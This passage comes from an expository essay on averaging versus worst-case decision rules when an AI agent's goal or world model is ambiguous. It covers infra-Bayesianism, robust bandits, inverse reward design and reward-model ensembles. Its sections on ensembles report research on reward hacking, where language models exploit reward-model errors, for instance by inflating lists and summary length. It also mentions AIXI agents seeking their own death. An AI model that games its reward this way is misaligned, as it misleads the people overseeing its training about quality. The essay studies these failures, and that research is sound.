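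Their "perilous" environment shows how the treatments can give different results. At every step the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 and the reward equals the action's number. Each time the agent chooses action 2, the environment has a 1/2 probability of stopping before it gives the reward. Later rewards count for less, with the first multiplied by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on.

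Always choosing action 1 is safe and worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the agent always chooses action 2, it receives the first reward with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1/4. Under death, this policy is worth

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + …) = 2/3

so the agent should play safe.

Under the ignorance interpretation, rewards continue after the prediction stops, and the agent assumes they are as low as possible. With a lowest possible reward of 1, the remaining rewards total at least 1 if the prediction stops before the first payment, at least 1/2 if it stops before the second, and so on. This adds 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + … = 2/3 to the value of the risky policy. Renormalising removes the chance that the prediction stops, so the agent expects a reward of 2 at every step.

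| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | safe |
| Ignorance, least reward 0 | 1 | 2/3 | safe |
| Ignorance, least reward 1 | 1 | 4/3 | risky |
| Renormalising | 1 | 2 | risky |

The choice under ignorance depends entirely on the least possible reward. If that reward is m, the risky policy is worth 2/3 + 2m/3, so it is better than the safe one when m exceeds 1/2. How cautious maximin is therefore depends on which outcomes the agent considers possible. An agent that has wrongly ruled out rewards below 1 chooses the risky policy, even though it assumes the worst outcome it considers possible.

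The death treatment also depends on where zero sits on the reward scale, because the agent compares living with a payoff of 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the two actions pay 0 and 1. Under death, the safe policy is then worth 0 and the risky one 1/3, which reverses the choice. The choice stays the same under ignorance or renormalising, because the subtraction lowers the value of both policies by the same amount. Earlier work on AIXI found that agents with negative rewards seek their own death for this reason.

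Which treatment makes sense depends on why the probability is missing. A program that gets stuck in a calculation has not described a death, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. Renormalising has a different weakness, which is that there seems to be no standard way to redistribute the missing probability. The most common method uses whatever predictions are available at each step, so in the perilous environment it ignores exactly the cases in which something unknown happens.

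The ignorance treatment has the technical advantage that a computer can approximate the value of a policy from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value, although nobody can tell how close they are at any point. This isn't generally possible under the death treatment if rewards can be negative. However, the ignorance treatment gives a designer less freedom to choose what the agent cares about, because an interrupted history must have the utility of its worst continuation. Under the death treatment, the designer can give it any utility.

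Neither point shows that an ignorant agent should expect the worst. Wyeth and Hutter concede that their view of semimeasures doesn't inherently justify pessimism, and they suggest that someone might still find a well-founded way to renormalise.

### Leaving gaps on purpose

The gaps in AIXI's hypotheses are accidental, but infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, includes them deliberately. The reason, Kosoy explained in an interview with Filan (2021), is that the real world is more complex than any hypothesis an agent can work with. It contains the agent itself, which is too big to fit inside one of its own hypotheses, and it may contain other agents that are just as complex. An agent that considers only complete descriptions of the world is therefore wrongly certain that one of them is correct.

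Kosoy suggests that hypotheses should describe properties of the world instead. For example, in a world that produces an endless sequence of bits, an agent might hypothesize that every even-numbered bit is 0 and have no view about the odd-numbered ones. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution under which the even bits are certain to be 0, including those under which the odd bits follow a pattern that no computer could calculate.

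In a later interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy argued that averaging over the set, for instance by treating the odd bits as tosses of a fair coin, can stop the agent from learning even the regular part of the world. For example, suppose that every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is 1, and that the agent starts with equal credence in two hypotheses.

| | Even bit is 0 | Odd bit is 1 | Both |
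|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

A is exactly right about the even bits, but B assigns each pair of bits a slightly higher probability. After 100 pairs, Bayes' rule has shifted the odds towards B by a factor of about 2,200. The agent now expects two in five of the even bits to be 1, although every even bit so far has been 0. It has lost its correct belief about the even bits because of a guess about the odd bits that was included in A only to complete the hypothesis.

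A third hypothesis that was right about both the even and the odd bits would solve the problem here, but the agent can include one only if the odd bits follow a pattern it can compute. If A were an incomplete hypothesis that predicted only the even bits, the odd bits could not count against it.

### A prior over incomplete hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent has a credence in each hypothesis, as an ordinary Bayesian does, but each hypothesis is a credal set. It chooses the act g with the highest value of

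V(g) = c₁·min₁(g) + c₂·min₂(g) + … + cₙ·minₙ(g)

where cᵢ is its credence in hypothesis i and minᵢ(g) is the lowest expected utility of g on any distribution in that hypothesis's set. It averages across hypotheses and applies maximin inside each one. If the two readings of M form one set and N is a separate hypothesis, this is the calculation that gave half a dose each (act b) a value of 29.

This differs from maximin over everything the agent considers possible. Suppose a new treatment is worth 45 on both readings of M and 15 on N. The infra-Bayesian agent values it at 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 15 = 42 and prefers it to b. An agent that also took the minimum over N would value the treatment at 15 and b at 20, so it would choose b even if its credence in N were one in a million.

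The difference matters for a common objection to worst-case reasoning, which is that in the worst case you have a stroke in the next few seconds, and nobody should choose a plan by how well it handles that. Kosoy replies that the agent can have a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, learn it, and plan accordingly, so the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

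The agent can also keep a hypothesis on which anything might happen and still choose between acts. Suppose it gives 5% credence to a hypothesis on which, whatever the agent does, Eva may suffer any harm, so that every act is worth −100 at worst. This subtracts 5 from the value of every act and leaves their order unchanged, just as an event with a fixed payoff does in the indifference methods of Armstrong and O'Rourke. The hypothesis would matter if some act still helped in the worst case. An act that guaranteed 20 more than the others on this hypothesis would gain 1 overall, so the agent would take the precaution if it lost less than 1 in expected value across the other hypotheses.

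The reply to the objection works only if the agent has divided its possibilities into hypotheses sensibly. The far-fetched reading on which "Eva" was a code name for the drug shows how important this division is. The values of the acts are the same in every row of this table.

| How the agent divides its credence | Choice |
|---|---|
| 0.9 to M with two readings, 0.1 to N | b, half a dose each |
| 0.9 to M with the code name as a third reading, 0.1 to N | no treatment |
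| 0.89 to M with two readings, 0.01 to the code name, 0.1 to N | b, half a dose each |
| 0.45 to M with Eva as x, 0.45 to M with Eva as y, 0.1 to N | a, full dose to x |

The code name determines the agent's choice if it is treated as a reading of M, but hardly affects the choice if it is treated as a hypothesis with a credence of 1%. If the agent treats each original reading as a separate hypothesis, it is averaging over them.

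One proposal is to start with detailed hypotheses, weighted by their simplicity, and replace each with a coarser one that the agent can compute with. The gaps in the hypotheses then come from the limits of the agent's computing power. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series, describes how an agent can merge the states of a detailed model and still have a guarantee about its performance in the original. But this doesn't help with Eva, because saving computation isn't the reason her identity was left open.

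### Updating without abandoning the plan

Like any other maximin agent, an infra-Bayesian agent that applies Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in a set may abandon its plan after hearing news. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. One is the probability the distribution gave to the news, and the other is the expected utility the agent's plan would have earned if the news had been different.

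Epstein and Schneider's two-stage urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, illustrates the rule. The agent planned to bet on "black or yellow", for a prize of 100, and has now learned that the ball is not yellow. If there are k black balls, a bet on black wins in k of the original 90 cases. The agent also counts the 60 − k cases in which the ball would have been yellow and it would have won anyway. That makes 60 cases out of 90, whatever k is, so black is worth 66.7. Red wins in 30 cases, and the yellow cases may add only 15 more, so red is worth as little as 50 and the agent keeps to its plan by betting on black.

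Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule. The rule violates consequentialism because the bet depends on yellow balls, which the agent knows were not drawn.

The rule helps in Eva's case but doesn't fully solve the problem. An agent that updated in the simpler way still gave each girl half a dose after finding a record that named x as Eva. Suppose again that, if N is true, the record is equally likely to name either girl. An agent that keeps to its best plan gives y the full dose (act c) if the record names y. If the record names x, the agent has two serious options.

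| Act if the record names x | M, Eva is x | M, Eva is y | N | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: full dose to x | 100 | 60 | 30 | 57 |
| d: large dose to x, small to y | 70 | 60 | 32.5 | 57.25 |

Both plans are worth 60 on M in the worst case, so the agent ignores the 30 points that a would add if Eva is x. It then chooses d, which N puts ahead by a quarter of a point. The agent therefore holds back part of Eva's dose even though it has found a record that identifies her.

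A more specific hypothesis would correct this. If the agent moved a credence of 0.01 from M to a separate hypothesis under which Eva is definitely x, the first plan would be worth 57.4 and the second 57.35. Infra-Bayesian agents need such hypotheses in their priors to benefit from good news, because an improvement adds to a plan's value only if it raises the minimum under some hypothesis.

### When the gap contains a predictor

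Taking the minimum is also useful when the unknown part of the world includes something that predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers the agent two boxes. The second box holds a thousand dollars, and the predictor has put a million in the first only if it expected the agent to leave the second. People who take only the first box end up with far more money than people who take both, but a standard argument for taking both is that the money is already in place.

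In her interview with Filan, Kosoy described a hypothesis that leaves the prediction completely open but says that a false prediction would lead to infinite utility. The agent never sees a false prediction, so its observations never contradict this claim. A false prediction also can't be the worst case, so the agent plans for a correct one and takes only the first box. Averaging over the possible predictions would fail, because any act that might falsify the prediction would then have infinite value.

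The method fails in some versions of the problem. Suppose the first box is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to leave the second box after seeing the first one full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, it leaves the first box empty, so the agent never sees that box full and can't show that the prediction was wrong.

### Learning when only part of the world is regular

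In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only the result of the one it chose. In the simplest theories, each arm has a fixed distribution of results. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, replaces this distribution with a credal set, and later papers call this version a robust bandit.

Before the game starts, an adversary secretly chooses the true hypothesis h\* from a list that the learner knows. Each of the T rounds has four steps.

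1. The learner chooses an arm x.
2. The adversary chooses a distribution from the set that h\* assigns to x.
3. Chance draws an outcome y from this distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y), which it can calculate from the arm and the outcome.

The benchmark is the most that someone who knew h\* could guarantee per round:

V\* = max over x of [ min over P in h\*(x) of the expected value of r(x, y) under P ]

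The learning regret is T·V\* minus the learner's expected total reward. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Two roads run from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The hypothesis fixes the average number of trips residents make and the average number on the crossing road. It leaves open how residents divide their trips between the beach and the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights.

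Suppose there are 1,000 trips by residents and 500 on the crossing road, and the lights at each junction repeat every minute. If every light is red half the time, drivers wait a total of 250 minutes, however the residents divide their trips. No other setting has a better worst case, so 250 minutes is the benchmark. If the city knew that everyone would go to the beach, and lights could be red for as little as six seconds, it could reduce the total to about 169 minutes. A learner whose total stays at 250 minutes still has no learning regret.

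Kosoy accepts this weaker standard in exchange for assuming so little. A common alternative compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. But *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a result showing that when decisions are made over several steps, the loss relative to that benchmark can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The standard is stricter if the list of hypotheses is rich. Several hypotheses can be true at once, because a detailed one and a vague one may both fit the world. A learner with low regret on every hypothesis then does about as well as the most favourable true one allows. If the list includes the true hypothesis that everyone goes to the beach, the learner has to approach 169 minutes. This makes Kosoy's reply about worst cases precise, since the learner exploits any regularity that one of its hypotheses describes.

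These guarantees also need the learner to see enough to calculate its reward. The city can measure how long drivers wait, but Eva's agent sees the same things whichever twin she is, so it can't tell whether it has just earned 100 or −20. The theory therefore applies to gaps in what an agent can predict about its outcomes, and much less directly to uncertainty about what its goal refers to.

### What a learner can guarantee, and compute

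Kosoy proved that a large class of robust bandits has a learning regret of order √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The regret is then about 100 times some constant over 10,000 rounds and about 1,000 times that constant over a million rounds, so the average regret per round falls by a factor of ten.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of decisions. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict its own movements fairly well but not the behaviour of the people around it, who may respond to what it does. They improved the earlier bound for linear problems from quadratic to linear in the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class. They also obtained regret of order √T for tasks with a finite number of states and actions, improving on the previous best bound of order T^(2/3).

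Their learner forms its predictions with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money whenever the hypothesis is true and the market's odds are far from its credal set. Another bettor makes money when the market overestimates the learner's reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that no outcome changes the bettors' total wealth. No bettor can profit forever from a fixed pool of money, so the odds can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis or overestimating the learner's reward.

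These results concern how much experience a learner needs. Appel and Kosoy did not address how long its calculations take. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026), Kosoy and Pathak gave the first case with an efficient learner. It runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem size and the number of rounds.

In this case, the arms and the outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy, given the arm. A technical condition rules out equations whose solution set touches the outcome ball only at its edge.

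The simpler of their two learners uses an ellipsoid to record which average outcomes it considers possible for each arm. The ellipsoid starts small, so at first it leaves out many outcomes the adversary could produce. The learner chooses the arm whose worst outcome within the ellipsoid is best, plays it for a block of rounds, and averages the outcomes. If the average lies inside the ellipsoid, the learner has earned at least roughly V\* per round. Otherwise, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include the average, which it needs to do only a few times.

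This learner assumes the worst among the outcomes it considers possible, but it is optimistic about which outcomes are possible. It never needs to learn about bad outcomes that the adversary could produce but doesn't. This policy is better than listing every conceivable danger in advance, at least when the learner can tolerate a few surprises.

With blocks of a fixed length, the learning regret is of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds. The second learner ends a block as soon as the results are too far from the ellipsoid, which reduces the regret to order √T, or 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak proved the first bound mostly themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement. No learner can do better than order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require that much regret.

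The efficient case is narrow. It doesn't cover the traffic lights, for example, because waiting time is not a linear function of how long each light stays red. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for many scheduling, routing and logic problems that have no known ones.

One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Many everyday problems have this shape, such as a doctor's choice of treatment when each patient either has or lacks certain symptoms. Small problems may still be manageable, but no known method stays fast as the list grows. The problem also becomes hard if the arms form a general shape with flat sides, or if the equations multiply the arm, the outcome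 and the unknown quantities together.

In these cases, maximin itself is hard to apply. Even a learner that already knew the true hypothesis would have no efficient way to find the arm with the best worst case. A fast method for finding that arm would not always be enough, because Kosoy and Pathak construct another problem in which learning is hard even though planning is easy.

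## How averaging and worst-case rules perform when the goal is ambiguous

Eva's agent never finds out how well it did, so we can't tell from its case which rule works best. Researchers can find out through experiments in which they give an agent training evidence that fits several goals, withhold the true goal, and score what the agent does in new situations.

### The terrain nobody mentioned

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that people write reward functions with particular situations in mind. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function that works well on a training map of 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot must then cross maps that are 5% lava, which she never thought about. If it follows her reward function literally, it may drive into the lava.

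Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. The robot assumes that

probability of the stated reward, given the true one ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces on the training map, and β reflects how good the robot thinks Alice is at writing rewards. Because the training map has no lava, V is the same whether the true reward penalises lava, ignores it or favours it. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore stay exactly where they started.

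Suppose that crossing one square of lava saves the robot 2 points over taking a detour, and that the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The net gain from crossing is then −8, 2 or 12. An averaging robot crosses because the mean gain is 2, while a maximin robot takes the detour because the worst case is −8. An averaging robot would also take the detour if it initially believed that unfamiliar terrain is usually bad, but Alice's reward gives no evidence for or against that belief.

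Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the worst-case rule because maximising expected reward gives the same plan as using the mean of the possible rewards, which ignores how much they differ. Their robot sampled rewards that could explain Alice's and picked the route with the highest worst-case reward. It reliably avoided lava when it had a direct indicator for each type of terrain. It also did better than a robot that took Alice's reward literally when it had only raw sensor readings. The task was much harder for both robots when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on familiar terrain, which could mistake lava for the target. The experiment did not include a robot that averaged the possible rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the worst-case rule.

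### Finding a common zero

As in Eva's case, maximin needs a common zero, which Alice's reward doesn't define. If the detour counts as 0 on every sample, crossing has a worst value of −8 and the robot takes the detour. If crossing counts as 0, the detour is worth 8, −2 or −12, so its worst value is −12 and the robot crosses. Maximin selects whichever route is set to zero unless the other is better on every sample.

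Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, which determine what the robot does when in doubt. If the starting position is given a reward of zero, the robot tends to stay put when the samples disagree widely. If typical behaviour on the training map is given a reward of zero, the robot falls back on routes like those it would have taken there. The third method compares each route with the others available under the same reward. The training reference worked best in a preliminary test, probably because the test maps were similar to the training map, and the researchers expected the best choice to vary with the situation.

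A worst-case rule can take the minimum over a whole route or at each step. Suppose a route crosses one square of lava and one of ice. Under one sampled goal, lava is worth −5 and ice +5, and under the other, the values are reversed. The whole route is worth 0 under both, but taking the minimum at each step gives −10, as though the goal could change on the way. The step-by-step minimum is too pessimistic if the goal is fixed, but it worked substantially better, probably because the robot had only a limited number of samples, and a single sample rarely contains the worst case for every kind of terrain.

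A cautious robot also avoids good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers thought the robot could make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) found in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that a version that asks the designer performs substantially better in new environments.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face a similar problem on a larger scale. They ask people which of two responses is better, train a reward model to predict the answers, and then use its scores to train the language model or to pick the best of many responses. If they optimise hard enough for the score, they get responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. The score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

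One defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores. The table applies the three rules to invented scores from five models, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
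|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One model overrates it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 1 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| All models overrate it | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If only the first two responses are available, the mean picks the wrong one and the two cautious rules pick the right one. When the third is also available, all three rules pick it. The models give the third response the same value, so there is no disagreement to penalise and its minimum equals its mean.

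Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences, which made quality easy to measure. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different seeds, and in some runs they reversed 25% of the preference labels to simulate disagreement among people. When they used the small models to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, averaging and the two cautious rules all beat the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, however, averaging eventually led to overoptimisation, while the cautious rules did not.

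The cautious rules were less successful when the scores were used to train the language model. They reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty (weight 0.01) for drifting from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes and turned each copy into five reward models per task, giving 25 per task at each size. These had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. But on two of the tasks, pairs of reward models from different pretraining runs gave their top score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time.

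On a summarisation task, the largest single models produced summaries that beat the original language model's 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%. The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of models. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall, though the cautious rules did slightly better with smaller models on summarisation. This fits the results of Coste and colleagues, whose main experiments used even smaller models. Caution seems to help most when individual models make large mistakes that the others don't share.

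Eisenstein and colleagues also found five kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. For example, about 8% of the responses in the preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after training with an ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistant's responses were. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes.

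Reward models also lack a common zero point. Preferences between responses depend only on differences in score, so a model that adds 10 to every score for a given question fits the data equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of responses towards zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead subtracts each model's average score on held-out responses to the same question before taking the minimum.

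### What more members can't fix

Research in 2026 has explained much of this pattern. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from

−β · log( average of e^(−score/β) )

This is equivalent to Hansen and Sargent's rule applied to scores, with the mean at one extreme of β and the minimum at the other. The variance penalty approximates this rule and is exact when the scores follow a bell curve. In the table, the response that one model overrates gets −1.5 with the penalty, although no model scored it below 1. The exact formula with the matching β of 1 gives 1.2. The penalty is so large because one model gave the response a very high score, but a high score is not evidence that the response is worse than its lowest score suggests. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, since five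 scores are too few to estimate their distribution in more detail.

Adding reward models to an ensemble reduces only the errors they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the number of models n grows, the result of training on their mean approaches that of training on the average of all the reward models that the procedure that produced them could generate. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many models halve it. The limit is the ideal result if the procedure has no systematic bias, but otherwise the ensemble converges on the biased goal.

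Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how quickly the benefit runs out. If J models each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 60% of a single model's, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 50.5%. Adding more models can't reduce it below 50%. The remaining error matters more when the agent chooses from more responses. Under certain assumptions about the distribution of errors, the upper bound on how much the highest-scoring response can be overrated grows with the square root of log K, where K is the number of responses, so it doubles when K rises from 10 to 10,000.

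They also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. Five scores of 4 could mean a quality of 4 and no error, or a quality of 0 and a shared error of 4. Distinguishing these cases requires an outside check, such as a program that verifies the answer. Even a better judge is an imperfect check, because its own random errors look exactly like errors the whole ensemble shares.

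Different models used as judges may still make correlated errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined judgements of several evaluators at first became more accurate on school mathematics problems. With further training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as had happened with a single evaluator.

A worst-case rule could cover errors that all ensemble members share if its set of goals included some that no member represents. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) optimizes for the worst case over rewards that are correlated with the stated one. The designer has to choose how strong the correlation must be, and the study uses different values for different tasks. The result therefore depends on which possibilities the designer includes, as in the example of Eva's code name.

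### Cheese in the corner

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. A mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top left corner may learn to go to the corner instead. In a new maze, it will then navigate skilfully to that corner and ignore the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue a proxy for the intended goal.

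*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary training, which maximises the average reward over mazes, with training that minimises the largest expected regret in any maze. In an invented example of why the rule matters, a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise.

| Maze | Share of training | Mouse that seeks the corner | Mouse that seeks the cheese |
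|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 98% | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1% | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that seeks the corner has an average reward of 0.98 and the other has 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best result could produce either. Maximin ranks them equally because both get 0 when the cheese is out of reach. Neither has any regret in that maze, since no mouse could do better there, but the largest regret across all mazes is 1 for the mouse that seeks the corner and 0 for the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise found that a worst-case rule based on value can lead to the wrong goal when some situations offer little reward whatever the agent does.

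Maximising average reward can provably produce an agent that pursues the proxy if mazes that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare enough compared with the margin of error in training. By contrast, an agent whose worst-case regret is within a given margin of the smallest possible is provably within the same margin of the best possible performance on every mix of mazes.

The second guarantee is so strong because the mouse can see where the cheese is, so one policy can have no regret in any maze. Eva's agent can't see which twin she is, so every treatment has some regret under at least one interpretation. The guarantee also requires training to include mazes that distinguish the goals, with correct rewards. The agent's evidence is then ambiguous only because such mazes are rare, and an adversary that looks for high regret can make them common.

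Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with regret-based methods in three simple grid worlds, varying the share of informative mazes from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. The regret-based methods store mazes in which the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score, and train on those more often. In the world where the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these methods succeeded with a share of 1%, and some with less. The most advanced method also edits stored mazes to make similar ones. When it could calculate the best possible score exactly, it succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested.

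Developers seldom know the best possible score, so the other version of the method used the highest score the agent had achieved in a maze. This failed in a world where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the informative ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. High scores were hard to reach by chance in the informative mazes, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could do there and selected them too rarely. Ordinary training did better than the advanced method. The regret-based methods also failed when training contained no informative mazes, unless the edits could create some.

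### When feedback leaves the goal open

People may not be able to give correct rewards in the cases that matter. In one experiment, evaluators watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved because they mistook a hand in front of a ball for a hand holding it. Every reward model trained on such feedback would learn the same mistake, so neither taking the minimum reward across the models nor calculating regret would correct it.

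Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. The approval then counts in favour of holding the ball. In their theory, an outcome has features of various strengths, and

value of an outcome = sum of (actual strength × worth) over its features

feedback = sum of (believed strength × worth) over the same features

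The evaluator's beliefs and feedback are known, and the worth of each feature has to be inferred.

Suppose a cleaning robot's evaluator only sees rooms that she believes have a clean floor and an unbroken vase, and she rates them 5. The clean floor could be worth 5 and the unbroken vase 0, or the floor 1 and the vase 4, so her feedback doesn't determine the value of a clean floor with a broken vase. If she also gives a 1 to a room that she believes has a clean floor and a broken vase, the unbroken vase must be worth 4. A room with a dirty floor and an unbroken vase is then worth 4 too, although she has never rated one.

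Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity consists of exactly those differences between possible goals that would not have changed any of the feedback. It vanishes if the features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed she saw. Her beliefs can be wrong, as long as they are varied enough and the system knows what they are. Prior knowledge can also remove the ambiguity. If the robot knew that the floor and the vase mattered equally, it could infer from a single rating of 5 that each was worth 2.5.

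Without such knowledge, the worst case has no lower limit. The vase could be worth 1,000 and the floor −995, and the first rating would still be 5. A maximin agent would therefore refuse to risk the vase whenever it had another option whose value it could determine from the feedback. An averaging agent would have to rely on its prior beliefs about vases, like the robot facing lava.

The theory assumes that the evaluator's beliefs are known and that she can give exact numerical ratings. Lang and Forré show that a richer model of her beliefs can replace the true one under certain conditions. They suggest building the richer model from the internal features of a large AI model, but have not tested this in practice.

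### When the world model is in doubt

In these experiments, researchers varied or hid the goal, while the agent knew what its actions would do or could learn by trying them. Alice's robot plans with a map that is correct except for the reward. Hahami and colleagues point out that a language model's next state is the text so far plus what it just wrote, so only the reward is uncertain. An agent unsure how the world works has to consider several possible futures, each of which may bring different information. The reversals in Epstein and Schneider's urn arise from such information, so an experiment that scores finished responses can't produce them.

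The worst-case rule may perform better when only the world model is uncertain. Much of its difficulty here arose because the rewards had no common zero, but an agent with one settled goal can use the same utility scale for every model. Observation can also reveal an error shared by all the agent's world models, if the error affects something the agent can see.

The evidence against averaging is also specific to heavy search. The mean did worst when a system searched thousands of responses for one that a reward model overrated. Eva's agent chooses among four treatments, so it is far less likely to find one that its model overrates. An agent that searched a huge number of plans using a flawed world model could have the same problem. None of the experiments included an agent that discarded its best model and relied on a less credible one.

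## Asking, testing and waiting

The rules compared so far all take the ambiguity about Eva as given. But the agent can find out who she is before it treats anyone if a record identifies her or the doctor who wrote the instruction remembers which girl it referred to. Suppose the answer settles only what the agent's best model, M, implies, and doesn't change the agent's credences of 0.9 in M and 0.1 in the rival model N. The agent then gives the full dose to x (act a) if Eva is x, which is worth 91, and the full dose to y (act c) if she is y, which is worth 59.

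### What an answer is worth

| Rule | Value without the answer | Value with the answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, equal weights | 37 | 75 | 38 |
| Maximin | 29 | 59 | 30 |
| Maximin, if the agent can randomise | 33.7 | 59 | 25.3 |
| Discarding M and acting on N | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The gain is the most each agent should pay to ask. If the price is between 30 and 38, an averaging agent asks, and a maximin agent gives each twin half a dose without asking. An agent that has discarded M has no reason to ask at any price, because c is the best act on N whatever the doctor says. A minimax-regret agent would pay the most, up to 53, because paying to ask leaves it short of the best act by exactly the fee on either reading, while the smallest worst-case shortfall it can achieve without asking is 53.

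The averaging agent's gain from the answer depends on how unsure it is. If it gives reading 1 a weight of w, the gain is 76(1 − w) when w is above 0.47 and 86w when w is below that. The gain peaks at about 40, where a and c tie, and drops to 3.8 when the agent is 95% sure that Eva is x. A maximin agent that allows any weight on either reading would still give up 30 for the answer at that point, because it ignores how sure it is.

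Unreliable answers separate the two rules further. If the doctor names the right girl four times out of five, the averaging agent's expected value rises from 37 to 58.8. The best plan for a maximin agent is to give x the large dose and y the small one (act d) if the doctor names x, and to choose c if the doctor names y. This guarantees 48.4, compared with 29 from half a dose each. But both readings are still possible after the doctor answers, so a maximin agent that reconsiders at that point goes back to half doses and gains nothing. A maximin agent that can't commit to a plan may even refuse free information. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) values information for maximin agents by the best plan they could fix in advance. It proves that information, valued this way, has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit adds no more value than the one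 before.

### When waiting pays

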